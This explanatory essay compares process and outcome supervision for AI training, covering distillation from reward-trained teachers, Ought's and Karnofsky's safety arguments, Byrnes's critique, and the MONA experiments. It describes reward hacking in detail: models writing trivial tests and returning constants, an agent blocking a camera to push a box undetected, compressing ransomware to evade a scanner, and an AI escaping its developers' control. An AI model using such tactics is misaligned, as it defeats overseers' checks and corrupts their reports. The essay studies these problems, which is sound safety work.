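# Process-based supervision when the training data come from outcome-trained models

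## Process supervision, outcome supervision and learning from demonstrations

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of training an AI system on tasks that take several steps. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result, such as the answer to a maths problem, while process supervision gives feedback on each step, according to how good that step looks to a supervisor. Developers now often train one model on another's output, which can make it hard to tell which kind of supervision the second model has had. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a clear case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

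DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using maths, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. A rule-based checker rewarded the model for correct final answers, and a second rule rewarded it for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning said. DeepSeek then trained a more readable successor in much the same way, with an extra reward for sticking to one language. The successor wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 after removing those that were wrong or hard to read. It added about 200,000 samples from other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained six smaller models to reproduce the combined set. The smaller models' training had no reward stage, so no checker scored their answers.

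The kind of supervision the small models received matters to an older safety argument, which favors process supervision because a system trained on results may learn to game whatever measures them. Taken literally, the argument does not apply to the small models, since nothing they did in training was rewarded or penalized. But most of what they imitated came from a model that DeepSeek had rewarded for results, and only that model's successful attempts were included. It is therefore unclear whether the small models avoided the problem or inherited it from that model.

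### The terms, on one maths problem

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, who worked at DeepMind and compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? One of their models correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. Twelve is right. (They chose the example for its badness, so it says nothing about how often this happens.)

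Outcome supervision compares the 12 with the reference answer and gives full marks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this reward, for a problem $x$ and an answer $y$, as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y) = \text{correct}\},$$

which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Process supervision scores each of the $T$ intermediate steps, in the light of the problem and the steps before it, and adds up the scores:

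$$R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T.$$

Here a supervisor would accept the first multiplication and reject the sentence about two days in a day. Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution. Their instructions defined a major mistake as a step that stated something false or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. The second criterion depends on whether the solution can still reach the correct answer, so even human step labels are not independent of outcomes.

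Definitions of process and outcome supervision vary. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, distinguishes them by how detailed the feedback is, with process supervision revealing the reward at every step and outcome supervision revealing only the total. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also defines process supervision as feedback on each step, but adds as a benefit that it trains the model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". For the safety argument, the source of the scores matters more than their level of detail, because a score on every step can still contain only information about final answers.

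Imitation here means *supervised fine-tuning*. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* describes it as a second, smaller round of training, in which a model already trained on a mass of internet text learns to better predict a curated set of examples. For the mask problem, the developer supplies a written solution and adjusts the model to make each successive token of that solution more probable. The model does not attempt the problem itself, so there is no attempt to score.

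In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek's method samples 16 attempts at a question and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, an "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose four of 16 attempts at the mask problem end in 12 and receive a reward of 1, while the other twelve receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if one of the four right attempts contains the line about two days in a day, that line is reinforced as strongly as the sound arithmetic before it.

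*Distillation* trains one model, the student, with guidance from another, the teacher. For example, a small coding model can learn to reproduce a large model's solutions to programming exercises. The student can copy the teacher's text or match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which convey more information than the text alone. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat both methods as one family.

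*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training measure in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. For example, a model asked for a sorting function that passes five tests might write code that recognises the five inputs and prints the expected outputs. The definition covers process rewards as well as outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did not use learned reward models, including process-based ones, for its reasoning tasks because large-scale training tends to result in models exploiting their flaws.

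Uesato and colleagues find that fine-tuning tends to go with process supervision and reinforcement learning with outcome supervision, but not always. They class fine-tuning on human-written solutions as process-based, but they also class as process-based a form of reinforcement learning in which a judge trained on the human step labels picks the best of 96 candidates for each next step. Their most outcome-based method works by fine-tuning. The model writes 96 solutions to a problem, a filter keeps those with the right answer, and the model trains on those.

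DeepSeek did nearly the same thing to make its small models. The obvious difference is that DeepSeek used a new model as the student. This matters because the student's own attempts never go back through the filter. I would not put much weight on what the method is called, though. Uesato and colleagues write that imitating traces filtered by outcome "blurs together" with reinforcement learning. In their view, the category depends on the "broader data-providing procedure", which the training code often does not fully describe.

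### Ought's spectrum and a reader's question

The safety literature had its own version of the distinction before these experiments. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun for Ought, the research organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit, describes a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based systems. Process-based systems rely on breaking the task down in a way people can understand and supervising the reasoning steps directly. Developers optimise outcome-based systems end to end for the final result. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere in between.

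One of its examples is an adviser for business decisions. The outcome-based adviser is a neural network in the style of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. It learns from business returns how to make trades, launch products and hire people, so it comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based adviser imitates actions that a human supervisor, with the help of AI tools, judges to be good in advance. An intermediate adviser also imitates actions that people chose in advance, but when several look about equally good, it uses predicted long-term metrics to choose between them.

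Ought's list doesn't include an adviser that imitates the logged decisions of the MuZero-style network. This adviser would learn by imitation, like the process-based adviser, but outcome-based training shaped the habits behind every decision it copies, and a supervisor may never have judged those decisions sensible in advance. It has no obvious place on the spectrum because, in Ought's examples, the way a system learns and the source of its data change together.

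Ought's post does not strictly require human demonstrations. It says that building a process-based system requires reducing a long task to short sub-tasks that make sense independently, for which one can then generate "human (or human-like) demonstrations and feedback". It does not define "human-like". DeepSeek's recordings read like a person thinking aloud, which might be enough on a loose reading. They fall short on a stricter reading, in which the reasoning must also derive from human reasoning. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human reasoning to imitate before its reward training, because the company suspected that human patterns would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek later made the successor's style more conversational.

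Elsewhere in the post, Ought gives a stricter condition for parts that people did not build themselves, which is that each be "constructed and understood by something whose behavior we understood". Under that condition, whether a student model counts as process-based depends on how its teacher was trained as well as on the form of the student's training data.

In the comments in 2022, a reader whom a reply calls Ivan came close to raising this problem. Ivan observed that hardly anyone outside the big companies trains language models from scratch, and asked whether fine-tuned models have the "safety profile" of process-based models or outcome-based ones. The reply took up a different point. Ivan was asking about fine-tuning in general, and text from reward-trained reasoning models was not yet standard training data. A comment under a later post, *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, makes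 the related suggestion that the same plan for supervising an AI's proposals may work through quite different mechanisms depending on whether the AI's abilities came from reinforcement learning or from pretraining and fine-tuning. A distilled model complicates that division, since its abilities come from fine-tuning on the outputs of another model trained with reinforcement learning.

### How a teacher's outcome training reaches a student

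A teacher can pass on what it learned from outcomes through recorded demonstrations, through scores for the student's steps, or through token probabilities.

With recorded demonstrations, as in the DeepSeek case, the teacher writes solutions and the student is fine-tuned on the text, without any access to the teacher's internals. Outcomes influence this text in two ways: rewards shaped how the teacher reasons before it wrote any solutions, and the developer usually discards the solutions that failed. Dropping the filter would remove only the second influence. The teacher may also have learned from an earlier model's text. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek used R1-Zero to produce the readable examples that R1 was first trained on, and many other models start with reasoning text filtered and polished from existing models before they do any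 reinforcement learning.

With **step scores**, the student writes its own reasoning and a second model, the judge, scores each step. The judge is often a *process reward model*. That name describes only its output, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* points out that training one does not require step-by-step data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for instance, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model instead of people to label steps for smaller ones.

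*AutoPSV* (2024) derives step labels from final answers alone. Its first model learns to predict, from a partly written solution, whether the solution will end correctly. If its confidence after three successive steps is 0.80, 0.78 and 0.30, the third step lowers it by about 62 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the method marks that step as the first error. A second model then trains on these labels. When an agent acts in an environment, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. It rewards a judge only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right, on the theory that a judge that reasons in writing will learn to check the steps along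 the way.

**Token probabilities.** In on-policy distillation the student again writes the text, and the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from recorded demonstrations to watching a grandmaster, whose games reach positions that a novice will rarely see. On-policy distillation is more like having someone grade each of your own moves from blunder to brilliant. The grade for token $y_t$, given the text $c_t$ before it, is

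$$r_t = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid c_t)}.$$

If the student gave a token probability 0.40 and the teacher would have given it 0.02, the grade is about −3.0, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.60 and the teacher would have given it 0.90, the grade is about +0.4. The teacher may be far larger than the student, but *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for this kind of training, notes that both must divide text into the same tokens.

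The formula contains no final answer, and its feedback is about as fine-grained as feedback can be. The procedure can still be seen as reinforcement learning with the teacher's probabilities as the reward, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) does. Outcomes then influence the student through whatever shaped those probabilities. Developers sometimes arrange this on purpose. A teacher that solves problems well from scratch may give poor guidance halfway through a student's muddled attempt, so *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach correct solutions from the student's own unfinished reasoning.

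Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common, and cite the public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among their evidence. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Qwen3-8B skipped every reinforcement learning stage and got its reasoning ability from both recorded demonstrations and on-policy distillation. Its teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model, had been through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

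## The argument that supervising the process is safer

Whether a student like Qwen3-8B escapes the problems of its reward-trained teacher depends on what the argument for process supervision actually claims. People who make the argument usually give several reasons at once. Separated into premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Developers usually cannot measure what they want from an open-ended task, so they train on a measurable stand-in, such as user ratings.
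2. Outcome supervision strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, even if nobody noticed how the system earned it.
3. More capable systems can find more ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted, and people will not detect all of them.
4. Suppose a supervisor scores each step on how useful it looks, before seeing what it leads to, and later results never feed back into training on that step. Training then does not reinforce a step for having set up a later payoff, which makes the system safer. (This is the *incentive claim*.)
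5. A system is safer if a supervisor has understood and endorsed each kind of step it learns. (This is the *legibility claim*.)
6. A system is safer if it copies its behaviour from people, because people do not behave catastrophically in the relevant ways. (This is the *human-source claim*.)

Premises 1 to 3 are the case against outcome supervision. Ought expects that, as systems improve, nearly all of their optimisation will go into producing high evaluations. If tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions is the easiest way to do this, a system will eventually do it.

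The incentive, legibility and human-source claims are separate reasons to expect process supervision to be safer, and a system can satisfy one without satisfying the others. If a supervisor approves an AI's proposal without knowing how the AI arrived at it, the incentive claim still holds, but the legibility claim is in doubt. Having people check every step supports the legibility claim, but the incentive claim is in doubt if the developer also rewards the final answer. A model trained only on human writing satisfies the human-source claim, though perhaps no supervisor endorsed that writing.

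A distilled student learns from the recorded solutions of a reward-trained teacher. The consequences of the student's own actions don't affect its training, so the incentive claim seems to apply. But no person wrote the solutions, and perhaps no supervisor read them.

### Where the argument comes from

Ought writes that its post contains almost no new ideas, and gives most of the credit to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, the first author of DeepMind's paper on word problems. Its own emphasis is on legibility. Ought points out that engineers had no record of telescopes like the James Webb Space Telescope to go by, but expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Ought wants developers to be able to trust AI systems for the same sort of reason.

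Uesato and colleagues make both the legibility claim and the incentive claim. On legibility, they suggest that feedback on steps selects for reasoning that people understand, whereas training on final answers may find strategies that people struggle to follow. Their evidence for this was slight. Adding reinforcement learning on final answers to a fine-tuned model reduced wrong answers and increased reasoning errors, but the increase was not statistically significant. To explain the incentive claim, they consider a system whose actions can change what its users will later prefer. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences does not affect the rating of the action that caused it, so training does not favour causing such changes.

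Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, called process supervision inherently safer and cited Ought in support. They cited Uesato and colleagues, among others, for the danger that a model will learn to exploit its reward. OpenAI also reported that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance that a developer gives up for safety, and here the supposedly safer method performed better. OpenAI trained one reward model on step labels and another on final answers, generated many solutions to each problem, and used each reward model to choose the highest-scoring solution. The step-trained reward model chose correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. This is good evidence about finding correct solutions, but it has little bearing on safety, because in this comparison OpenAI did not train a model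 to earn high step scores, so no model had the chance to learn to game them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar case in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which compared learning a process to practising under an expert coach. Anthropic expected that people would still understand the steps, because a system would have to justify them, and that systems would not be rewarded for succeeding in inscrutable or harmful ways. It also hoped that supervisors would penalise individual steps towards deception or hoarding resources. Supervisors can do this only if they recognise such steps, whereas the claim about incentives does not depend on that ability.

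Holden Karnofsky (2022) gave another version in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, which he based heavily on conversations with Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, examines this version in *Thoughts on process-based supervision* and reports that Karnofsky cited Ought and got the idea mainly from Christiano. Several organisations published the argument, but with the possible exception of Anthropic's version, it reached them through a small circle of people who read and talked to one another, so their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to five.

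Byrnes first understood the idea as a claim about legibility and was not persuaded, complaining that he wanted "a plan, not a hope". He pictured an AI working on cheaper laser sensors for cars. It thinks for a while, prints a step such as listing the existing technical approaches, then thinks again and prints another. Each printed step is the *outcome* of thinking that nobody can see, even though the steps look like a process that people can follow. The AI could spend its thinking time on something quite different from what it prints.

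After a comment thread of about 7,000 words with Karnofsky, Byrnes concluded that Karnofsky's version does not rely on seeing the thinking at all. The AI might think unobserved for five hours and then propose sending an email. This still counts as process-based supervision, provided that the AI had no internet access or human contact during those hours. Every so often, supervisors stop the AI before it carries out a proposal and judge how reasonable the proposal looks. Training then adjusts only the thinking that the AI has done since its previous proposal. What remains is the incentive claim, with hardly any legibility. (Byrnes believes that Ought's version works differently and depends on limiting the amount of hidden computation.)

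Ivan Vendrov doubts the legibility claim for a different reason. He thinks he could predict the behaviour and failures of a machine-learning system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment much better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Someone who understands each part of a large system may still not understand the whole. If so, he suggests, people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome well.

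These texts make the human-source claim less often. Byrnes would mostly expect a powerful AI to plan only in human-typical ways if nearly all of its training consisted of imitating human text. But he suspects that process supervision makes this less likely, because long stretches of hidden thinking let an AI develop methods that no person uses.

### The incentive claim in symbols

In *MONA* (“myopic optimization with non-myopic approval”), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) stated the incentive claim mathematically and tested it at Google DeepMind. Byrnes has since retitled his post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* because he thinks the two are the same idea.

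In ordinary reinforcement learning, training looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that does the following in each state $s_i$:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\Big( r_i + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big]\Big).$$

The first term, $r_i$, is the reward for the present step. It depends on the state and the chosen action, so it can also be written $r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$. The second term is the expected reward for all later steps, up to the last one, $T$, with a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. Because of this second term, a step that earns nothing can still be the best choice if it makes a large later reward possible. This is how reinforcement learning produces planning, including plans that the designers would object to.

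Myopic optimisation deletes the second term:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\, r(s_i,\pi(s_i)).$$

An agent trained like this has no reason to prepare for anything unless the preparation itself earns a reward. To make it useful again, Farquhar and colleagues divide the reward for a step into two parts:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\left( r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) \right).$$

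Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is *approval*, a supervisor's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can now learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose value the supervisor can see. The supervisor may use any method to make the estimate, such as asking the agent for an explanation or even commissioning a research project, except looking at what the action led to.

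For example, a company might train an agent to make money with a computer, and the agent might stumble on emailing ransomware. The company scans outgoing code and penalises anything malicious. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, since the ransomware still makes money. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA would not teach this, even if the supervisor had never thought of compression, because compressing the code does not make the step look any more useful to the supervisor.

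They also prove a result about what each kind of agent has reason to influence. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. To find these incentives, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, then looks for a path that starts at the agent's action, passes through the variable and ends at something that training maximises.

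Their Theorem 3.1 concerns an agent choosing an action $a_i$. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive over every state and every reward from then on, $s_i,\dots,s_T$ and $r_i,\dots,r_T$. Under MONA, it has a control incentive only over $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, which are the immediate state, the immediate reward and the supervisor's approval. (In the diagram $s_i$ comes just after the action, whereas in the formulas the agent is already in $s_i$ when it acts.) The proof is short. For ordinary reinforcement learning, there is a path to each later reward $r_j$:

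$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

Under MONA, an action still affects later states and rewards, but training on that action does not maximise any of the later rewards, so the path to them gives the agent no incentive. The theorem still leaves the agent with an incentive to control $r^A_i$, which means it can gain by making a supervisor overrate the current step.

### Two experiments

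Farquhar and colleagues first tried this on a programming task. For each short Python problem, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten tests and then wrote a program to solve it. A frozen copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The program's reward was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. To check whether the programs worked, the experimenters used better tests that played no part in training.

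The experiment used 649 problems for training and held out 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. This left room for training to improve its performance.

The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the model could write either careful tests, 70 per cent of which its program would pass, or one trivial test repeated ten times, which its program would always pass. All the tests are correct, so the rater gives both sets full marks. If we ignore the deduction for length and set $\gamma$ to 1, ordinary reinforcement learning values the careful tests at 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial ones at 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1. MONA values both sets at 0.1, so it doesn't penalise the trivial tests but gives the model no incentive to switch to them.

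Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than those trained with MONA but wrote worse programs, which did badly on the separate tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary model given a sorting problem wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model usually repeated one test and returned a constant.

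Both methods gave the same rewards for the same steps. They differed only in whether the reward for the program also affected the training of the test-writing step. Scoring every step was therefore not enough to prevent the hack, which counts against looser versions of the safety argument that rely on a score for each step as the safeguard. A third experiment, in which a model had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality, supported the same conclusion.

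The results depend partly on the set-up, however. The deduction for length was typically between 0.2 and 1.0, which is large compared with the maximum reward of 1 for passing every test, and Farquhar and colleagues think it probably made the hack more attractive. When the model was not instructed to program badly, it still learned the hack under ordinary reinforcement learning but learned nothing new under MONA. The experiment is better evidence that MONA avoids this hack than that it makes models more capable.

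The other experiment, Camera Dropbox, does not use a language model. An agent moves around a small grid, usually four squares by four, that contains two boxes and a hole. It receives 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 with every move. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can push one box into the camera's line of sight, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first box as well.

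If the honest route takes six moves and the hack takes 18 (made-up figures), the honest route is worth 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points and the hack is worth 2 − 0.18 = 1.82. The move that blocks the camera loses 0.01 points and earns nothing at the time, so it is worthwhile only because of points that arrive many moves later.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of moves ahead that training took into account, from a single move, as in MONA, to the whole 50-move episode. They calculated approval from how promising each position would be for an agent that pushed in one box and stopped. With this approval, the single-move agent did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, agents became more likely to block the camera.

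They then made the approval less accurate by adding random noise. The noisier it was, the further ahead an agent had to look to do the task well, probably because neighbouring positions differ in value by only a few hundredths of a point, which noise can easily hide. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. In this grid, the short horizon prevented the hack, and approval mainly made a short-sighted agent competent.

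A short-sighted agent might also avoid the hack only because it never discovers it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. The network stopped using the hack in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the intended behaviour. So MONA can remove this hack from an agent that already uses it, at least when the approval is accurate. The approval in this experiment was very accurate because the experimenters calculated it from the goal they actually wanted, which supervisors of real tasks can't do.

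The result depends on the horizon because the hacks in both experiments require a preparatory step that brings little or no advantage by itself. Farquhar and colleagues define a *multi-step* reward hack as one in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high return and neither is sufficient alone. Training reinforces the preparatory step only if it credits that step with the later reward, and a short enough horizon prevents this.

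The agent may still learn the preparation for a hack if it happens to score well for an unrelated reason, and may then need to look only a little way ahead to exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a given horizon rules out a given class of hacks, although they consider hacks that an agent finds by accident much less dangerous than those it finds by optimising for them. They also built a simulated auction, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach bidders to collude. The bidders experimented with collusion but never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

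### Hacks within a single step

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits inside one step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected outputs. A chatbot that flatters its user does so within a single reply. The researchers argue that people can usually detect single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, and that developers should choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately. It is uncertain how small the steps would have to be for a system much more capable than people.

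Byrnes made much the same point about Karnofsky's version. Training would favour proposals that look better than they are, and the accompanying explanations could turn by degrees into manipulation and even disinformation wherever the supervisors cannot check. Karnofsky replied that a tendency to oversell one's proposals is not the kind of behaviour that leads to an AI catastrophe. Byrnes accepted this, and agreed that the method solves the particular problem it addresses, which is the accidental reinforcement of small, unnoticed grabs for power. (Others object that scoring a model's reasoning will teach it to conceal things, a separate problem that concerns what the supervisor scores.)

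### Goals that training did not ask for

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree more seriously about whether removing an incentive from training also removes the corresponding goal from the system. Byrnes thinks it may not. An AI can better predict how a supervisor will rate a proposal if it predicts the proposal's consequences, because the supervisor is also thinking about them. Proposals with good consequences will tend to get good ratings. An AI that came to care about the consequences would therefore do well in training, and training would reinforce this concern rather than remove it.

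If such an AI gave up some of its present score for a later goal, training would discourage that. But training would not discourage the goal as long as the goal and the score favor the same proposals. They might favor different proposals only in some unfamiliar situation, such as a real opportunity for the AI to escape its developers' control, and by then a correction could come too late. Byrnes adds that an AI that thinks for a long time before each proposal gets plenty of practice at planning, inventing strategies and predicting its supervisors, all of which would help it pursue such a goal. He doesn't have this worry about a system that thinks very little between proposals, although he doubts that it could achieve much.

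Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) makes a related objection. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, a model can learn to do some optimising of its own while it runs, whatever its training rewarded. They concede much of this, noting that ordinary language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. They also say that a model whose developers have given it a lasting "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Theorem 3.1 can't settle the matter, because it describes what the training objective favours, and a network may generalise in other ways.

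In reply, Karnofsky grants that a system could acquire dangerous goals like this under process-based supervision, but thinks it noticeably less likely than trouble from directly reinforcing the pursuit of unintended outcomes. He also suggested that, under process-based supervision, it may matter less if the scores happen to correlate with goals other than the intended one. Byrnes allows that this is possible, but thinks it would only mean that outcome-based supervision is even worse. Byrnes bases his own expectations on the assumption that future AI will learn by reinforcement somewhat as a human brain does within a lifetime, and he warns that they may not apply to language models.

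The experiments on MONA provide little evidence about this disagreement. The programming models faced the same kind of problem in evaluation as in training, and the grid environment offered the agent no goals beyond boxes and points. Testing Byrnes's worry would require putting a myopically trained model in a new situation where pursuing some longer-term goal and maximizing the next approval score call for different actions.

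### The cost in capability

Byrnes is more concerned that process-based supervision may leave an advanced AI unable to do anything significant. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent idea, but a supervisor who hadn't followed the whole design would struggle to tell. The AI has no stake in the project and will propose whatever looks best, so the supervisor must be able to pick out the one useful email from a thousand or a million that look much like it. Byrnes thinks this could require redoing a large part of the project.

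An AI's information gathering is especially hard to supervise. Suppose the AI says it is unsure about a rule on laser safety and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile if the AI really is unsure. A supervisor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but cannot see what the AI knows, and training rewards the AI for whatever sounds most reasonable. Byrnes concludes that this would produce an AI that asks for information that *seems* useful to its supervisors, which may not be the information it needs.

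OpenAI found a negative alignment tax in mathematics, where a reader can check most steps against the lines above them. That result doesn't directly answer Byrnes's argument, which is about long projects in which the reasons for a step are spread over months of work. Byrnes also accepts that the tax might be zero or negative for the systems that existed when he wrote.

Farquhar and colleagues have a more general reply. Suppose there is an expert whose policy is $\pi$, and the supervisor's approval for an action equals the reward that the expert could expect to earn from that point on. They prove that an agent trained perfectly with MONA then does at least as well as the expert from every state:

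$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\pi}(s).$$

The agent can outperform the expert because it picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position, even if the expert would not have picked it. An agent that perfectly imitated the expert would only match the expert. With ideal approval, MONA finds the best possible policy. But these results assume approval that accurately values every available action, and Byrnes's aeroplane example is about how hard such approval would be to get. The theorem shows that the method is not inherently limited to human-level performance, but not how close a real supervisor could come to giving ideal approval.

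There is less disagreement that the method gives up strategies nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a mistake and later admired. Byrnes, like Farquhar and colleagues, uses it as an example of what would be lost, since a supervisor would not have approved the move in advance. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues think giving up such strategies will be worthwhile for some systems much more capable than today's. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

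### Was it ever the consensus?

As labs turned to outcome rewards for their reasoning models, some researchers began to describe process supervision as a safety norm that the field had abandoned. In a 2025 online discussion, one of them claimed that the safety community had agreed a couple of years earlier to prioritize process-based reinforcement learning over outcome-based reinforcement learning, citing passages from Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, Uesato and colleagues, and Lightman and colleagues. In this researcher's view, training on outcomes had perhaps never been a hard red line, but it had been a line of some kind.

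Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, remembered it differently. He said many people at OpenAI had wanted to avoid process-based training for safety reasons, because they did not want to put pressure on the model's written reasoning. At Google DeepMind, he could think of perhaps five to ten people, among thousands of employees, who favoured it on safety grounds. He would have been surprised to learn that it was central to Anthropic's thinking, though he allowed that the claim might fit Anthropic best, since the company had published it. Another participant agreed with Shah that some safety researchers had tried to maintain such a position and most had not.

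These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The passages show that people at three leading labs published the argument, but not how many of their colleagues believed it. Most of the texts share a common origin, which fits Shah's memory of a small group. However, his figures are recollections, and he had an insider's view of only one of the three labs.

Shah still favoured process-based training, but for a narrower range of tasks than talk of an abandoned norm would suggest. He did not think he would ever have told labs to avoid outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers, such as most of the problems DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. He cared much more about long tasks with vague standards of success. He said there were some signs that labs would extend outcome rewards to those tasks too, but reasoning models had existed for only about a year, and he did not regard the question as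 settled.

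## What agency means and whether outcome training produces it

The case for process supervision assumes that a system rewarded for results will come to pursue results, including in situations its developers did not plan for. People often describe this as outcome training producing agents, but "agent" is ambiguous because machine-learning researchers also use it for any program that acts in an environment, even one that only pushes boxes around a grid. Of two stricter definitions, one depends only on how a system behaves and the other on how it would behave if its actions had different effects. A student model trained on recordings of another model's behavior can meet one definition without meeting the other.

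### Agency as predictable behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure how goal-directed a system is. In its example, a block of cheese is placed at random to the left or right of a mouse. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's goals can only give each direction a probability of 0.5, but one who assumes that the mouse wants cheese and sometimes makes mistakes can predict better.

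Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the size of this improvement. For a single decision $D$ among $n$ options, made after observing $S$, it is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the mouse's actual policy and $U$ is the goal the observer attributes to it. For each possible level of success at $U$, the only prediction $\pi'$ allowed is the most random policy that achieves it, so the observer assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. The best prediction gives the cheese a probability of 0.8 and has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing evenly, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

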